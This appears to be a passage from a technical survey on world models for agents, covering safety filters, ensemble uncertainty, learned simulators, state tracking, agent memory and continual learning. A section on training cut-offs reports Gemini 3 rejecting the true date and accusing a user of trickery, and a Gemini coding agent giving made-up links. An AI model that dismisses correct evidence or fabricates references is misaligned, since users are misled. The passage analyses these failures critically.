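A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors and blocks forbidden actions, whatever the model predicts. The delivery robot's filter might prevent it from pushing any door faster than a slow walk. This would protect people behind the door even if the model had no variable for them, but it would slow every trip. The filter also blocks only the actions that someone thought to forbid. Wang and colleagues add that a filter can keep behaviour within limits without showing that the model behind it is sound, so it may hide a fault that engineers ought to fix.

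A fallback is what the agent does when the filter rejects its plans or the model is too uncertain. Li and colleagues used a filter and a fallback while their robot collected data. The robot drew random walking commands, and a simple calculation predicted where each would take it. If that position lay outside a rectangular boundary, the robot drew another command. After a fixed number of rejections, it walked back towards the centre. It gathered about an hour of data this way, or 180,000 transitions, with little human help. Li and colleagues used the filter to collect data and didn't test it, so their work doesn't show how many accidents it prevented. The filter also relied on the robot's estimate of its own position, which drifts, so an operator could recentre the boundary with a joystick.

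A fallback has to be safe in the situation where it starts. Stopping is usually safe in a corridor, but stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway may cause an accident. Wang and colleagues therefore require a feasible and sufficiently fast way back to an acceptable state.

### Can the model know where it is wrong?

The main objection to remedies based on uncertainty estimates is that the estimates can fail exactly where data are missing. Networks with the same design and training data may all make the same wrong prediction about a situation absent from that data.

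Some evidence suggests that an ensemble's models do disagree more where data is missing. In Ni and colleagues' slot-machine example, disagreement was about ten times as large for the machine without recordings. Singh also tested the released version of Li and colleagues' ensemble and found that ranking its predictions by disagreement came close to ranking them by error, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

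But the ensemble greatly understated the size of the errors. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated model. One cause is that the software feeds the same average prediction back to all five networks, which keeps their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. A larger λ can compensate if the disagreement is too small by a constant factor, but not if it falls further below the error as the rollout gets longer. Singh trained no policies, so it is unclear how much this harms behaviour. The good ranking is also limited evidence against the objection, because it comes from one robot with one gait and the released model may have trained on the test recordings.

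The wall task is a harder test, because a planner was searching for the model's mistakes. Tian and colleagues tried to identify failing plans by how far the predicted end state lay from anything in the training data. This did no better than guessing, since the planner had already found a plan whose predicted end state looked normal. Penalizing disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors did help, raising success from 39% to 61%. That is still well below the 76% that Tian and colleagues reached with their own check, probably partly because all five predictors had learned from the same faulty positions.

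Disagreement between the models in an ensemble cannot reveal something that all of them leave out. If five models have no variable for people, they will all predict a two-minute trip with no collision, and the penalty for disagreement will be zero. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe, although high disagreement is still a good reason to be careful.

### Three routes from the model to the world

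A world model can be used for planning and for training a policy on its rollouts. Wang and colleagues describe a third use, in which people judge other policies with it. Such a model might wrongly predict that the door never hits anyone.

| Use | How the error reaches people | What correcting the model changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | The robot picks the short corridor while somebody is behind the door | The robot's next plan |
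| Training in imagination | A policy learns to push doors open without slowing down | Nothing until somebody retrains the policy |
| Judging policies | The owner sees no collisions for a fast policy or a careful one, and installs the fast one | Nothing until somebody repeats the comparison |

Selecting options by the model's predictions also favours those it overrates, whether a planner, a training procedure or an owner with a list of candidates is choosing. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends testing a learned simulator under heavy optimisation to see whether a policy can exploit impossible contacts or mistakes in the reward.

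### Learned simulators as judges of robots

Roboticists now often test policies inside learned simulators because real trials are slow and can be dangerous. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a safety test in which a video model predicted what robot policies would do on a tabletop. In one scene, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the predicted video showed the gripper touching a person's hand. The researchers then rebuilt such scenes with real props and saw the unsafe behaviour there too.

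Some learned simulators also track real success rates closely. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard across eight policies, using 100 hours of computing on one type of high-end chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions. These are strong results for choosing between policies of clearly different quality. But a simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would still have a perfect correlation, so an owner can't learn from the correlation how often a robot will fail.

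Several studies find that learned simulators overestimate how often policies succeed. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models did this especially for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. This is probably because such models learn mainly from successful demonstrations. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes simulators that show a completed task after the robot has failed to grasp the object. Its training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The size of the problem varies widely between models. In *MiraBench* (2026), which changed scenes so that the task should fail, one model still showed success in 60% of about 30 clips and another in none.

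A flawed model can also underrate good policies. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a simulator used for comparison underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, while PrimeSim itself ranked all eight correctly and was off by no more than 7 points on any of them. Making a model more pessimistic is not enough to fix its errors. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) labelled every disturbed recording as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, which reduced the model's optimism but also made it undervalue actions that work.

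For safety, the kind of failure matters more than the rate. A policy that drops a cup and one that hits a hand may have the same success rate. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models and found that those that closely matched policies' success rates did not always reproduce why the policies failed or under which conditions. A model can also rank a new policy incorrectly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

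Learned simulators are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. When a simulator predicts an accident, engineers can rebuild that specific scene with props. They have much less to check after a run without accidents, and a simulator that doesn't represent people behind doors would never predict an accident involving them.

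## How does an agent keep track of the present situation?

A rollout starts from the agent's estimate of the present state, so even an accurate model predicts badly when that estimate is wrong. The agent has to keep revising the estimate as it acts, while the model's dynamics stay the same.

### Predict, observe, correct

The agent predicts how the state has changed since its last estimate, takes an observation and corrects the prediction. If b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s, then

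predicted b(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

corrected b(s′) = p(o | s′) × predicted b(s′) / p(o).

The first line adds up the ways of reaching s′ by action a from every state s the agent might have been in. The second line is Bayes' rule, where p(o | s′) is the chance of observation o if the state is s′. Dividing by p(o), the overall chance of o, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the door in the short corridor has a sensor that sends the delivery robot a report of "open" or "locked". It reports a locked door correctly 80% of the time, and it wrongly reports an open door as locked 10% of the time. An hour ago the robot drove through the open door, so its estimate for "open" was 1. Its model gives a 0.1 chance that somebody locks an open door within an hour, so the predicted estimate is now 0.9. Then the sensor reports "locked":

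P(open | "locked") = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.17 = 0.53.

This is below the threshold of 0.625, so the robot takes the long corridor. The door is still slightly more likely to be open than locked, because open doors are so common in the model that false reports of "locked" outnumber true ones. If a second report is "open", the estimate rises to 0.84 and the robot takes the short corridor instead.

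### Things out of sight

Sometimes the current observation contains no information about something the agent needs to track. When a person walks through a door and it closes behind them, the camera image is the same as if nobody were behind it. The agent then has to rely on memory for its estimate.

Suppose a person behind the door has a 50% chance of walking on in any ten seconds. After 30 seconds, the chance they are still there is 0.125. The door hits a person behind it with probability 0.3, so the risk of hitting someone is 0.0375, above the robot's limit of 0.01. After 50 seconds the risk is about 0.009 and the robot may go. The prediction step therefore also determines how fast the robot should forget the person, so that it doesn't push the door into people by forgetting at once or avoid the corridor for good by never forgetting.

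Kim warns against treating a good description of the current image, or a good short-term prediction, as evidence that a model can estimate a state. Better tests involve hiding an object for a while, returning the agent to a place it has left, or giving it a cue long before the cue matters.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had recorded, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a system that kept detecting the woman but repeatedly discarded her earlier positions.

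The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph at night. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path partly from the class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions, but stopped using them when the class changed.

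| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
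| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the system changed the woman's class, it lost her earlier positions and treated her as an object that had just appeared, although she had been walking for seconds. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the class had held long enough for the system to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. The system could use a person's observed speed to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Both the state estimate and the assumptions about how each class of object moves were therefore faulty.

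The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than its design allowed. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within its braking limits. It was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand, and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds could therefore have let the car stop in time, if the brakes had responded at once.

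The system then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It alerted the human operator only after that second was over, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

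Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version contained other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

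### Keeping track in text

An agent that runs on a language model keeps much of its state estimate as text. The model can read only what is in its context window, the text it processes at one time. Designers fill that window in several ways and often combine them.

| Form of memory | How it changes | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | The agent adds each action and observation at the end | The text grows, and old facts stay beside new ones |
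| Summary | The model rewrites it after each step | Details and doubts disappear |
| Retrieved notes | The agent stores notes elsewhere, and a search fetches those that resemble the question | The search fetches an outdated note |
| Structured record | The model or a program fills in set fields | The fields leave out something important |

*PABU* (2026) replaces the full history with a short text that the model learns to update from the previous text, the last action and the last observation. The robot's loop works the same way but uses probabilities instead of sentences, which can easily lose the uncertainty. After the sensor's first report, a summary might read "the door is locked", although the correct estimate was a 0.53 chance that it was open. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for storing conclusions from noisy observations as if they were certain.

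*Agent-BRACE* (2026) instead has the model write separate statements, each describing one aspect of the environment and labelled with how certain it is. The model must also fill in fixed fields, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying, though removing these fields reduced performance only slightly.

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) use a separate program that applies Bayes' rule and shows the language model only the resulting probabilities. They point out that one informative observation can make a language model settle on the wrong hypothesis. They tested their design on a classic puzzle, in which an agent must infer from unreliable sounds which of two doors hides a tiger, and on an exercise in planning a cyberattack. It did better than six alternatives, including a language model that tracked its beliefs in words. However, somebody has to give the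 program the possible states and their probabilities, which is feasible for a puzzle with two doors but much harder for an assistant that manages somebody's working life.

An agent also needs to keep its record of the present separate from its lasting knowledge of how the environment works. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) clears the record at the start of every episode but keeps the lasting knowledge. Otherwise, the agent might still treat "the door is locked" as a rule after somebody has unlocked it.

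### Old facts beside new ones

When a fact changes, an agent that relies on retrieved notes may retrieve the outdated one, because the old and new notes match the question about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this with 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. On the 468 facts kept for testing, a standard similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

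Sorting the two best matches by date put the current fact first 92.5% of the time. But the old version usually remained among the retrieved notes, where the language model writing the answer could still use it. Murshed compared a memory that overwrote old versions with one that kept them; both put the same note first for every question. When the notes showed no dates, keeping the old versions lowered the accuracy of two language models by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

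To overwrite a note, the agent must recognise that two notes describe the same fact. Matching names exactly worked for 97.2% of questions when every note used the full name. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. Approximate matching of spellings raised it to 71.4%. Applying approximate matching to the question instead raised it to 83.1%, but left the old notes in the store.

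An outdated fact can mislead a model even when the model is also given the current one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated fact reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. Every wrong answer repeated the outdated fact. But many of the "outdated" facts were true in the real world and their replacements false. For example, a later statement named Thomas Kyd instead of Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have repeated these facts partly because they had learned them in training, so the experiment probably overstates how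 much an outdated statement alone misleads a model.

People often reveal a change without announcing it. Suppose a user says that they cycle to work, and months later mentions a broken leg. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such cases, with three questions about each. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one takes the old fact for granted, and one makes an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan, that depends on the change. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but corrected a question that assumed the old fact only 30% of the time. When one fact undermined another, as the broken leg does the cycling, these figures fell to 69% and 14%. Stronger models have appeared since, so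 these scores no longer show what the best systems can do.

Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. When a new fact arrived, LightMem found the old one among its three closest notes 60.5% of the time, but judged only 3.3% of those old notes to need updating. Their own design, CUPMEM, decides whether the old fact needs updating as soon as the new one arrives. It also searches for other facts the change might affect and marks each one as current, outdated or unknown. With the small language model GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the same model without a memory system. Its weakest results, 32% and 43%, were on ordinary requests, so marking a fact as outdated did not reliably lead to a suitable plan.

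The "unknown" mark is useful because evidence against an old fact often doesn't supply a new one. For example, a broken leg rules out cycling but doesn't show whether the user now takes the bus. Marking a note as outdated instead of deleting it lets the agent recover from a mistaken match and still answer questions about the past. *PACMI* (2026) scores an outdated memory as an error only if the answer presents it as current.

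### When the training data end

A language model also has background knowledge in its parameters, which stops at a training cut-off. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists the dates for 20 models as of September 2026, though only ten have a published cut-off. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 with a cut-off of January 2025, a gap of 13 months. The gap was about four months for GPT-6 Astra and about three for Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. Web search can supply newer facts for one conversation but does not change the parameters.

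A model also has no clock. In *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, the developer tanaikech (2025) put the current date in the model's instructions, and the model then used the correct date. Providers commonly supply the date this way, according to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*. This method works only if the model accepts the date it is given.

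In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it the year was 2025. The model replied that it was still 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. That article and The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* both report that the model accepted the date once it could search the web.

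Search did not always correct a model's mistake about the date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's account from February 2026, quotes the model's reasoning about real news from that year. The model treated the reports as satire or a simulation, and cited the date in its instructions as further evidence of a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem was wasted effort. In a more serious case, a user wrote in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* that a Gemini coding agent had offered made-up links as references for a website.

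In terms of the robot's loop, Gemini 3 seems to have skipped the prediction step. Developers release a model months after its training data end, and people then use it for months or years, so even before seeing any evidence, a model should expect the present to be well after its cut-off. If it starts out almost certain that the year is 2024, further evidence may not help, because a convincing test would contain the same dates and news reports as reality. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under both explanations doesn't change their relative probabilities.

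Shorter gaps reduce the problem without removing it, because every model's knowledge becomes outdated while it is in use. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the suspicion was a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack that plants misleading text in a model's input. This is speculation, but resisting deception does conflict with staying up to date, because a model that rejects surprising text can't learn that the world has changed.

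### How much should one observation count?

The robot faces the same dilemma with its door sensor. If it assumes the sensor is never wrong, one false report of "locked" cuts its estimated probability that the door is open from 0.9 to 0, but if it assumes the reports are worthless, the estimate stays at 0.9 however many arrive. Bayes' rule weights the reports correctly only if the robot has accurate figures for how often the sensor is wrong and how its errors are correlated.

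Suppose the sensor reports "locked" ten times in a row. If its errors were independent, the chance that the door is open would be about 1 in 120 million. If there is also a 1% chance that the sensor is stuck and always reports "locked", that chance rises to 44%, because a working sensor would probably have reported "open" at least once even if the door were locked. Another report from the same sensor would add little, but a look through the camera would settle the question, because a stuck sensor doesn't affect the camera. Similarly, Karpathy could have invented his claims about the date but could not easily have faked the results of the later web search.

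When an agent has no time to check an observation against a second source, the weight it should give that observation depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Uber's one-second delay reduced the risk of braking unnecessarily, but at 44 mph the car travelled almost 20 metres in that time. After removing the delay, Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph and had made other changes. An agent can also respond to a doubtful observation with an action that is acceptable whether or not the observation is correct, such as opening a door slowly when somebody may be behind it.

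## How can a model keep learning without losing what it knew?

Unlike its state estimate, the delivery robot's parameters summarise many trips. How quickly they change depends on how much past experience the robot keeps.

Suppose the robot's parameter for the door is the share of remembered trips on which the door was open, and the robot avoids the short corridor once that share falls below 0.625. Then somebody locks the door and leaves it locked.

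| What the robot remembers | Locked doors in a row before it switches | Share open at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 openings and 1 locked door | 5 | 9/15 = 0.6 |
| 900 openings and 100 locked doors | 441 | 900/1,441 = 0.6246 |
| Only the last ten trips, all openings | 4 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

With the longest record, the robot loses five minutes on each of 441 trips, or almost 37 hours in total. With the ten-trip memory, it reacts fastest but can mistake bad luck for a real change. If the door is open on 90% of trips, the robot will by chance find it locked on four of the last ten about once every 250 trips, and will then abandon a corridor that is still the better one.

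The robot no longer sees the door once it takes the long corridor, so its builders could have it check the door on one trip in twenty. But the robot with the ten-trip memory would need to find the door open seven times before it switched back, because the first six openings would only replace older openings in its record. That would take about 140 trips. With either of the longer records, two openings would be enough, because the share had only just crossed the threshold. No length of memory can make up for a missing variable such as the time of day.

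### Forgetting, loss of plasticity and replay

The robot's simple model has a separate number for each door, so learning about one door doesn't affect the others. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many predictions. Suppose a network predicts every door in the building and then trains for a month on trips from the first floor only. Each training step improves its first-floor predictions, and nothing in the data penalises it for getting worse on the ground floor. Although nothing on the ground floor has changed, the network may lose what it had learned about it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

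Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which a network that has learned a lot gets worse at learning new things. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found it in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, which became worse at learning Vietnamese after long training on other text. Larger models kept the ability for longer, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The loss also appeared when the training data did not change over time, so changing data is not the only cause. These models are tiny by current standards, and the prediction that today's largest models will eventually lose plasticity too is an extrapolation.

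The usual protection against forgetting is a replay buffer, which stores past experience. *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes mixing this stored experience with new experience during training, so that the network has to fit both. A buffer has limited room, so designers must decide what to delete.

*The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022) compares several rules for choosing which experience to keep when the buffer is full. A first-in-first-out buffer deletes the oldest experience. Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of everything so far, by storing the t-th item with probability n/t once the buffer's n places are full. If the robot's buffer holds 1,000 trips, and it made 9,000 trips before a change to the door and 1,000 after, the first-in-first-out buffer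 contains only trips made since the change. The reservoir contains about 900 old trips and 100 new ones. If the door used to be open on 90% of trips and is now always locked, a model trained on the reservoir still predicts about a 0.81 chance that it is open, and the robot keeps driving up to a locked door.

Kessler and colleagues found that reservoir sampling reliably reduced forgetting in an agent that learned a series of small computer games. A larger buffer also prevented forgetting, but the agent failed to learn the harder new games. Because old data take up a share of every training batch, they protect old knowledge but also slow new learning.

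A more precise rule would delete only the data that the change has made wrong. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes deleting old experience collected in the part of the environment that has changed. With this buffer, three existing agents could adapt to local changes in reward. The delivery robot would discard its old trips through the door and keep its data from every other corridor. This works when the change is confined to one place, but a worn motor affects the robot everywhere.

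### Detecting a change and forgetting on purpose

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, tested whether an agent can detect such a general change itself and how it should then respond. A DreamerV3 agent controlled a simulated two-legged walker. At a fixed moment, Yang either doubled gravity, which is like adding a heavy load, or halved the strength of the walker's motors, which is like wear.

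Dreamer already computes a useful signal, the gap between its predicted and corrected codes. This prediction error rises when the dynamics change. But it also drifts while the agent is still learning, so a fixed limit would cause false alarms. Yang therefore measured how many standard deviations each new reading, z, lay above the average of the last 100 or so readings. A running total S then accumulates the excess:

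new S = max(0, old S + z − 0.5).

The alarm goes off when S exceeds 8. If the error jumps to two standard deviations above its recent average and stays there, each reading adds 1.5 and the sixth sets off the alarm. A single reading that high also adds 1.5, but three normal readings bring S back to zero. In each of three runs with doubled gravity, the alarm went off 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms before it. The method suits abrupt changes, but if a motor wears out slowly, the average rises with the error and the alarm may never go off.

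Yang compared three ways the agent could respond. It could continue training on its full buffer of about 150,000 transitions, cut the buffer to the newest 10,000 and keep its networks as they were, or restart the dynamics part of its model from scratch while keeping the policy and the encoder. The table shows average returns (higher is better).

| Change | Frames after the change | Keep training | Forget old data | Restart the dynamics |
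| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| | Next 60,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| | Next 60,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

The agent that kept training on everything never recovered, because most of its data described the walker's body before the change. Restarting the dynamics model eventually worked, but performance first fell further while the new model learned from scratch. Forgetting the old data avoided this further drop. Forgetting and restarting ended with returns that differed by no more than the variation between runs, so the advantage of forgetting is faster recovery. None of the responses came close to the return of roughly 900 from before the change, though a walker with half its strength may be unable to walk that well.

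When Yang increased gravity by only 50%, the agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900, while the one that forgot levelled off at about 716. The agent that forgot had discarded its old experience, much of which was still roughly right. An alarm that triggers forgetting after every detected change would therefore have made this agent worse.

In the main comparison, Yang triggered the responses at the known moment of the change. When the alarm triggered the forgetting instead, the benefit was similar, but Yang tested this only with doubled gravity. All the results come from one simulated task with three random seeds, and every run started from the same trained agent. The results show that old data can prevent recovery, but not how often this happens in other robots.

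### Will the old conditions return?

Forgetting is also harmful if the change is temporary. A companion study, *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026), compared permanent and recurring changes using five seeds.

They start from a simple formula. Suppose the robot estimates the chance that the door is open from N remembered trips, and a share ρ of these are stale, meaning that they date from before a change of size M. If σ² is the variance of a single trip's result, then

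expected squared error = (ρM)² + σ²/N.

The first term is the bias from stale trips, and the second is the random error from having few trips. Suppose the robot remembers 1,000 trips, 900 of them stale, and the true chance has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5. The full record's estimate is 0.36 too high. The ten newest trips give an unbiased estimate with a typical random error of 0.16, so the robot should use only those. If the chance has fallen only to 0.8, the full record's estimate is 0.09 too high and the ten newest trips have a typical error of 0.13, so the robot should use the full record.

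The simulated walker showed the same pattern. In one set of runs, keeping only the newest 10,000 transitions in the replay buffer lowered the return by 154 when the motors lost 40% of their strength, but raised it by 68 when they lost 50%. The next table compares this recent buffer with a full one and with one that keeps a more varied selection of past experience, modelled on *Augmenting Replay in World Models*.

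| Change | Everything | Newest only | Varied selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Strength alternates between half and full | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

By the time full strength returned, the agent that kept only recent data had already deleted the data it needed. Keeping a varied selection gave the highest average score in all three conditions with a change, although its lead was sometimes within the margin of error. It lowered the score by 120 points when nothing changed, but it looks like a reasonable default for an agent whose designers don't know what kind of change to expect. In a different simulated body, the varied selection gained less than the recent buffer after permanent damage but lost less when the changes recurred.

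Another algorithm, TD-MPC2, gained almost nothing from discarding old data after permanent damage, but lost 123 points from doing so when changes recurred. So there is better evidence that discarding data hurts when the data will be needed again than that it helps otherwise.

Yang and colleagues also tried to automate the choice, using the size of the change and how well the age of the data separated stale from current experience. When applied to finished runs, their method detected a permanent halving of motor strength one episode after it happened in all five cases, but chose the better buffer in only three. It chose correctly in 19 of 24 runs of various kinds. Detecting a change is easier than deciding which memories are obsolete. The delivery robot has the same difficulty with the building work, because on the first day it can't tell whether a door is locked for a month or for good. A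 notice from the building's manager would settle the question better than any statistic. Without one, the robot could stop training on its old records but keep them in storage so it could restore them later.

### A policy can forget what its model remembers

Kessler and colleagues trained their agent's policy inside the world model. They expected the policy to stay good at old tasks if the model still predicted those tasks correctly, so they did not try to protect the policy directly. Their results were encouraging, but they measured only the whole agent's performance, which cannot show which component has forgotten when performance drops.

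*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) examined the components separately. A DreamerV3 agent learned four small grid-world puzzles in sequence, such as finding a key to a door or avoiding lava, and its buffer never deleted anything. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a run passed if it ended with at least 0.6 on every puzzle. All three runs failed on the second puzzle, which involved finding a way through walls. The score on that puzzle fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, while the other three puzzles met the threshold.

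The policy, or actor, had lost the skill for that puzzle, but the world model had not forgotten it. The model's ability to tell rewarded steps from unrewarded ones was between 99% and 106% of what it had been when the agent first learned the puzzle, and it still predicted correctly when episodes would end. A developer who tested only the world model would have missed the problem. The equivalent in the delivery robot would be a model that still predicts a collision behind the door and a policy that no longer slows down.

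Freezing the policy might seem an obvious remedy. Nijjer tried this after the agent had learned one puzzle, while the world model went on to learn another, apparently without replay. The frozen policy's scores on the first puzzle were 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07. Its weights were intact, but the model had changed the codes that the policy received as input, so the same weights now produced the wrong actions. (A goal defined in terms of those codes could fail in the same way.)

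Nijjer then froze the world model at the end of the four-puzzle runs and retrained the policy on the lost puzzle, using only imagined rollouts. Dreamer's normal reinforcement learning failed in all three runs and in one also destroyed another skill. Imitation succeeded in all three. The policy generated many imagined attempts, the world model scored them, and the policy learned to copy the best quarter. The world model therefore still held the information needed for the skill, but Dreamer's usual training could not turn it back into reliable behaviour. Nijjer suspects that overoptimistic value estimates caused the failures but did not test this.

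When the agent practised its old puzzles this way while learning new ones, it retained its skill at all four puzzles in all three runs, and at all eight in a longer series. The practice added about 15% to the computation for four puzzles. Copying successful episodes from the buffer also kept every score above 0.6, though the hardest puzzle averaged 0.68 instead of 0.82. This simpler method does not depend on imagined results and may be enough for many purposes.

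Imagined practice can also teach dangerous habits if the scoring is wrong. In the lava puzzle, episodes usually ended within about ten steps, but each rollout ran for 15, and Nijjer's first scoring rule counted value the model predicted after the episode had ended. As a result, 10% to 38% of the attempts the policy copied ended in lava. Nijjer found the error by checking the selected attempts directly and corrected the rule.

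These results come from grid worlds, with a world model of 17 million parameters, three runs per experiment and one puzzle order per series. They are enough to refute the general assumption that protecting the model protects behaviour, but they do not show that larger agents forget in the same way. An agent that uses its model to make a new plan at every step might avoid the problem, since it has no separate policy to forget, but Nijjer did not test one.

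### Weights or external memory?

The developers of a language-model agent can also choose whether to train new knowledge into its weights or to leave the weights unchanged and store the knowledge in an external memory of notes or past attempts.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested the first option with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a small model on twenty facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training had repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when training had used 24 varied examples of each fact. The original model answered 91% correctly with the relevant fact in its prompt, although under more lenient grading. Even the better training method lowered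 the model's score on a set of unrelated questions from 81.0% to 62.3%.

How well a fact survived depended mainly on how O'Neill and colleagues taught the later facts. In a separate experiment, teaching ten later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on the earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, whereas teaching the earlier fact itself with varied examples made no clear difference. Learning a fact raised the log-probability of the sentence stating it, and for facts the model could no longer use at all, a median of 69% of that rise remained. A model's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone, which matters if the information is private or dangerous.

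The models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the invented facts contradicted what they already knew, which makes this a hard test. Other training methods may do better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a language model, partly on facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning replaced outdated facts most effectively but was sensitive to noisy rewards. Methods in which the model learns from its own earlier outputs kept old knowledge well but were poor at replacing it, a failure the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". Methods that only rewrote the prompt learned each new subject quickly but lost much of the gain when the subject changed.

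The most direct comparison of the two options favours keeping experience in the context over updating the weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent attempted each task before learning from it, so the scores measure how much earlier tasks helped. It succeeded 28.8% of the time without any learning, 37.0% with reinforcement learning on its weights, 49.4% with the best way of keeping past attempts in its context, and 51.6% with both. The gain from adding reinforcement learning to the best context method is small compared with the variation between runs, but adding it raised the average under all four ways of choosing which attempts to keep.

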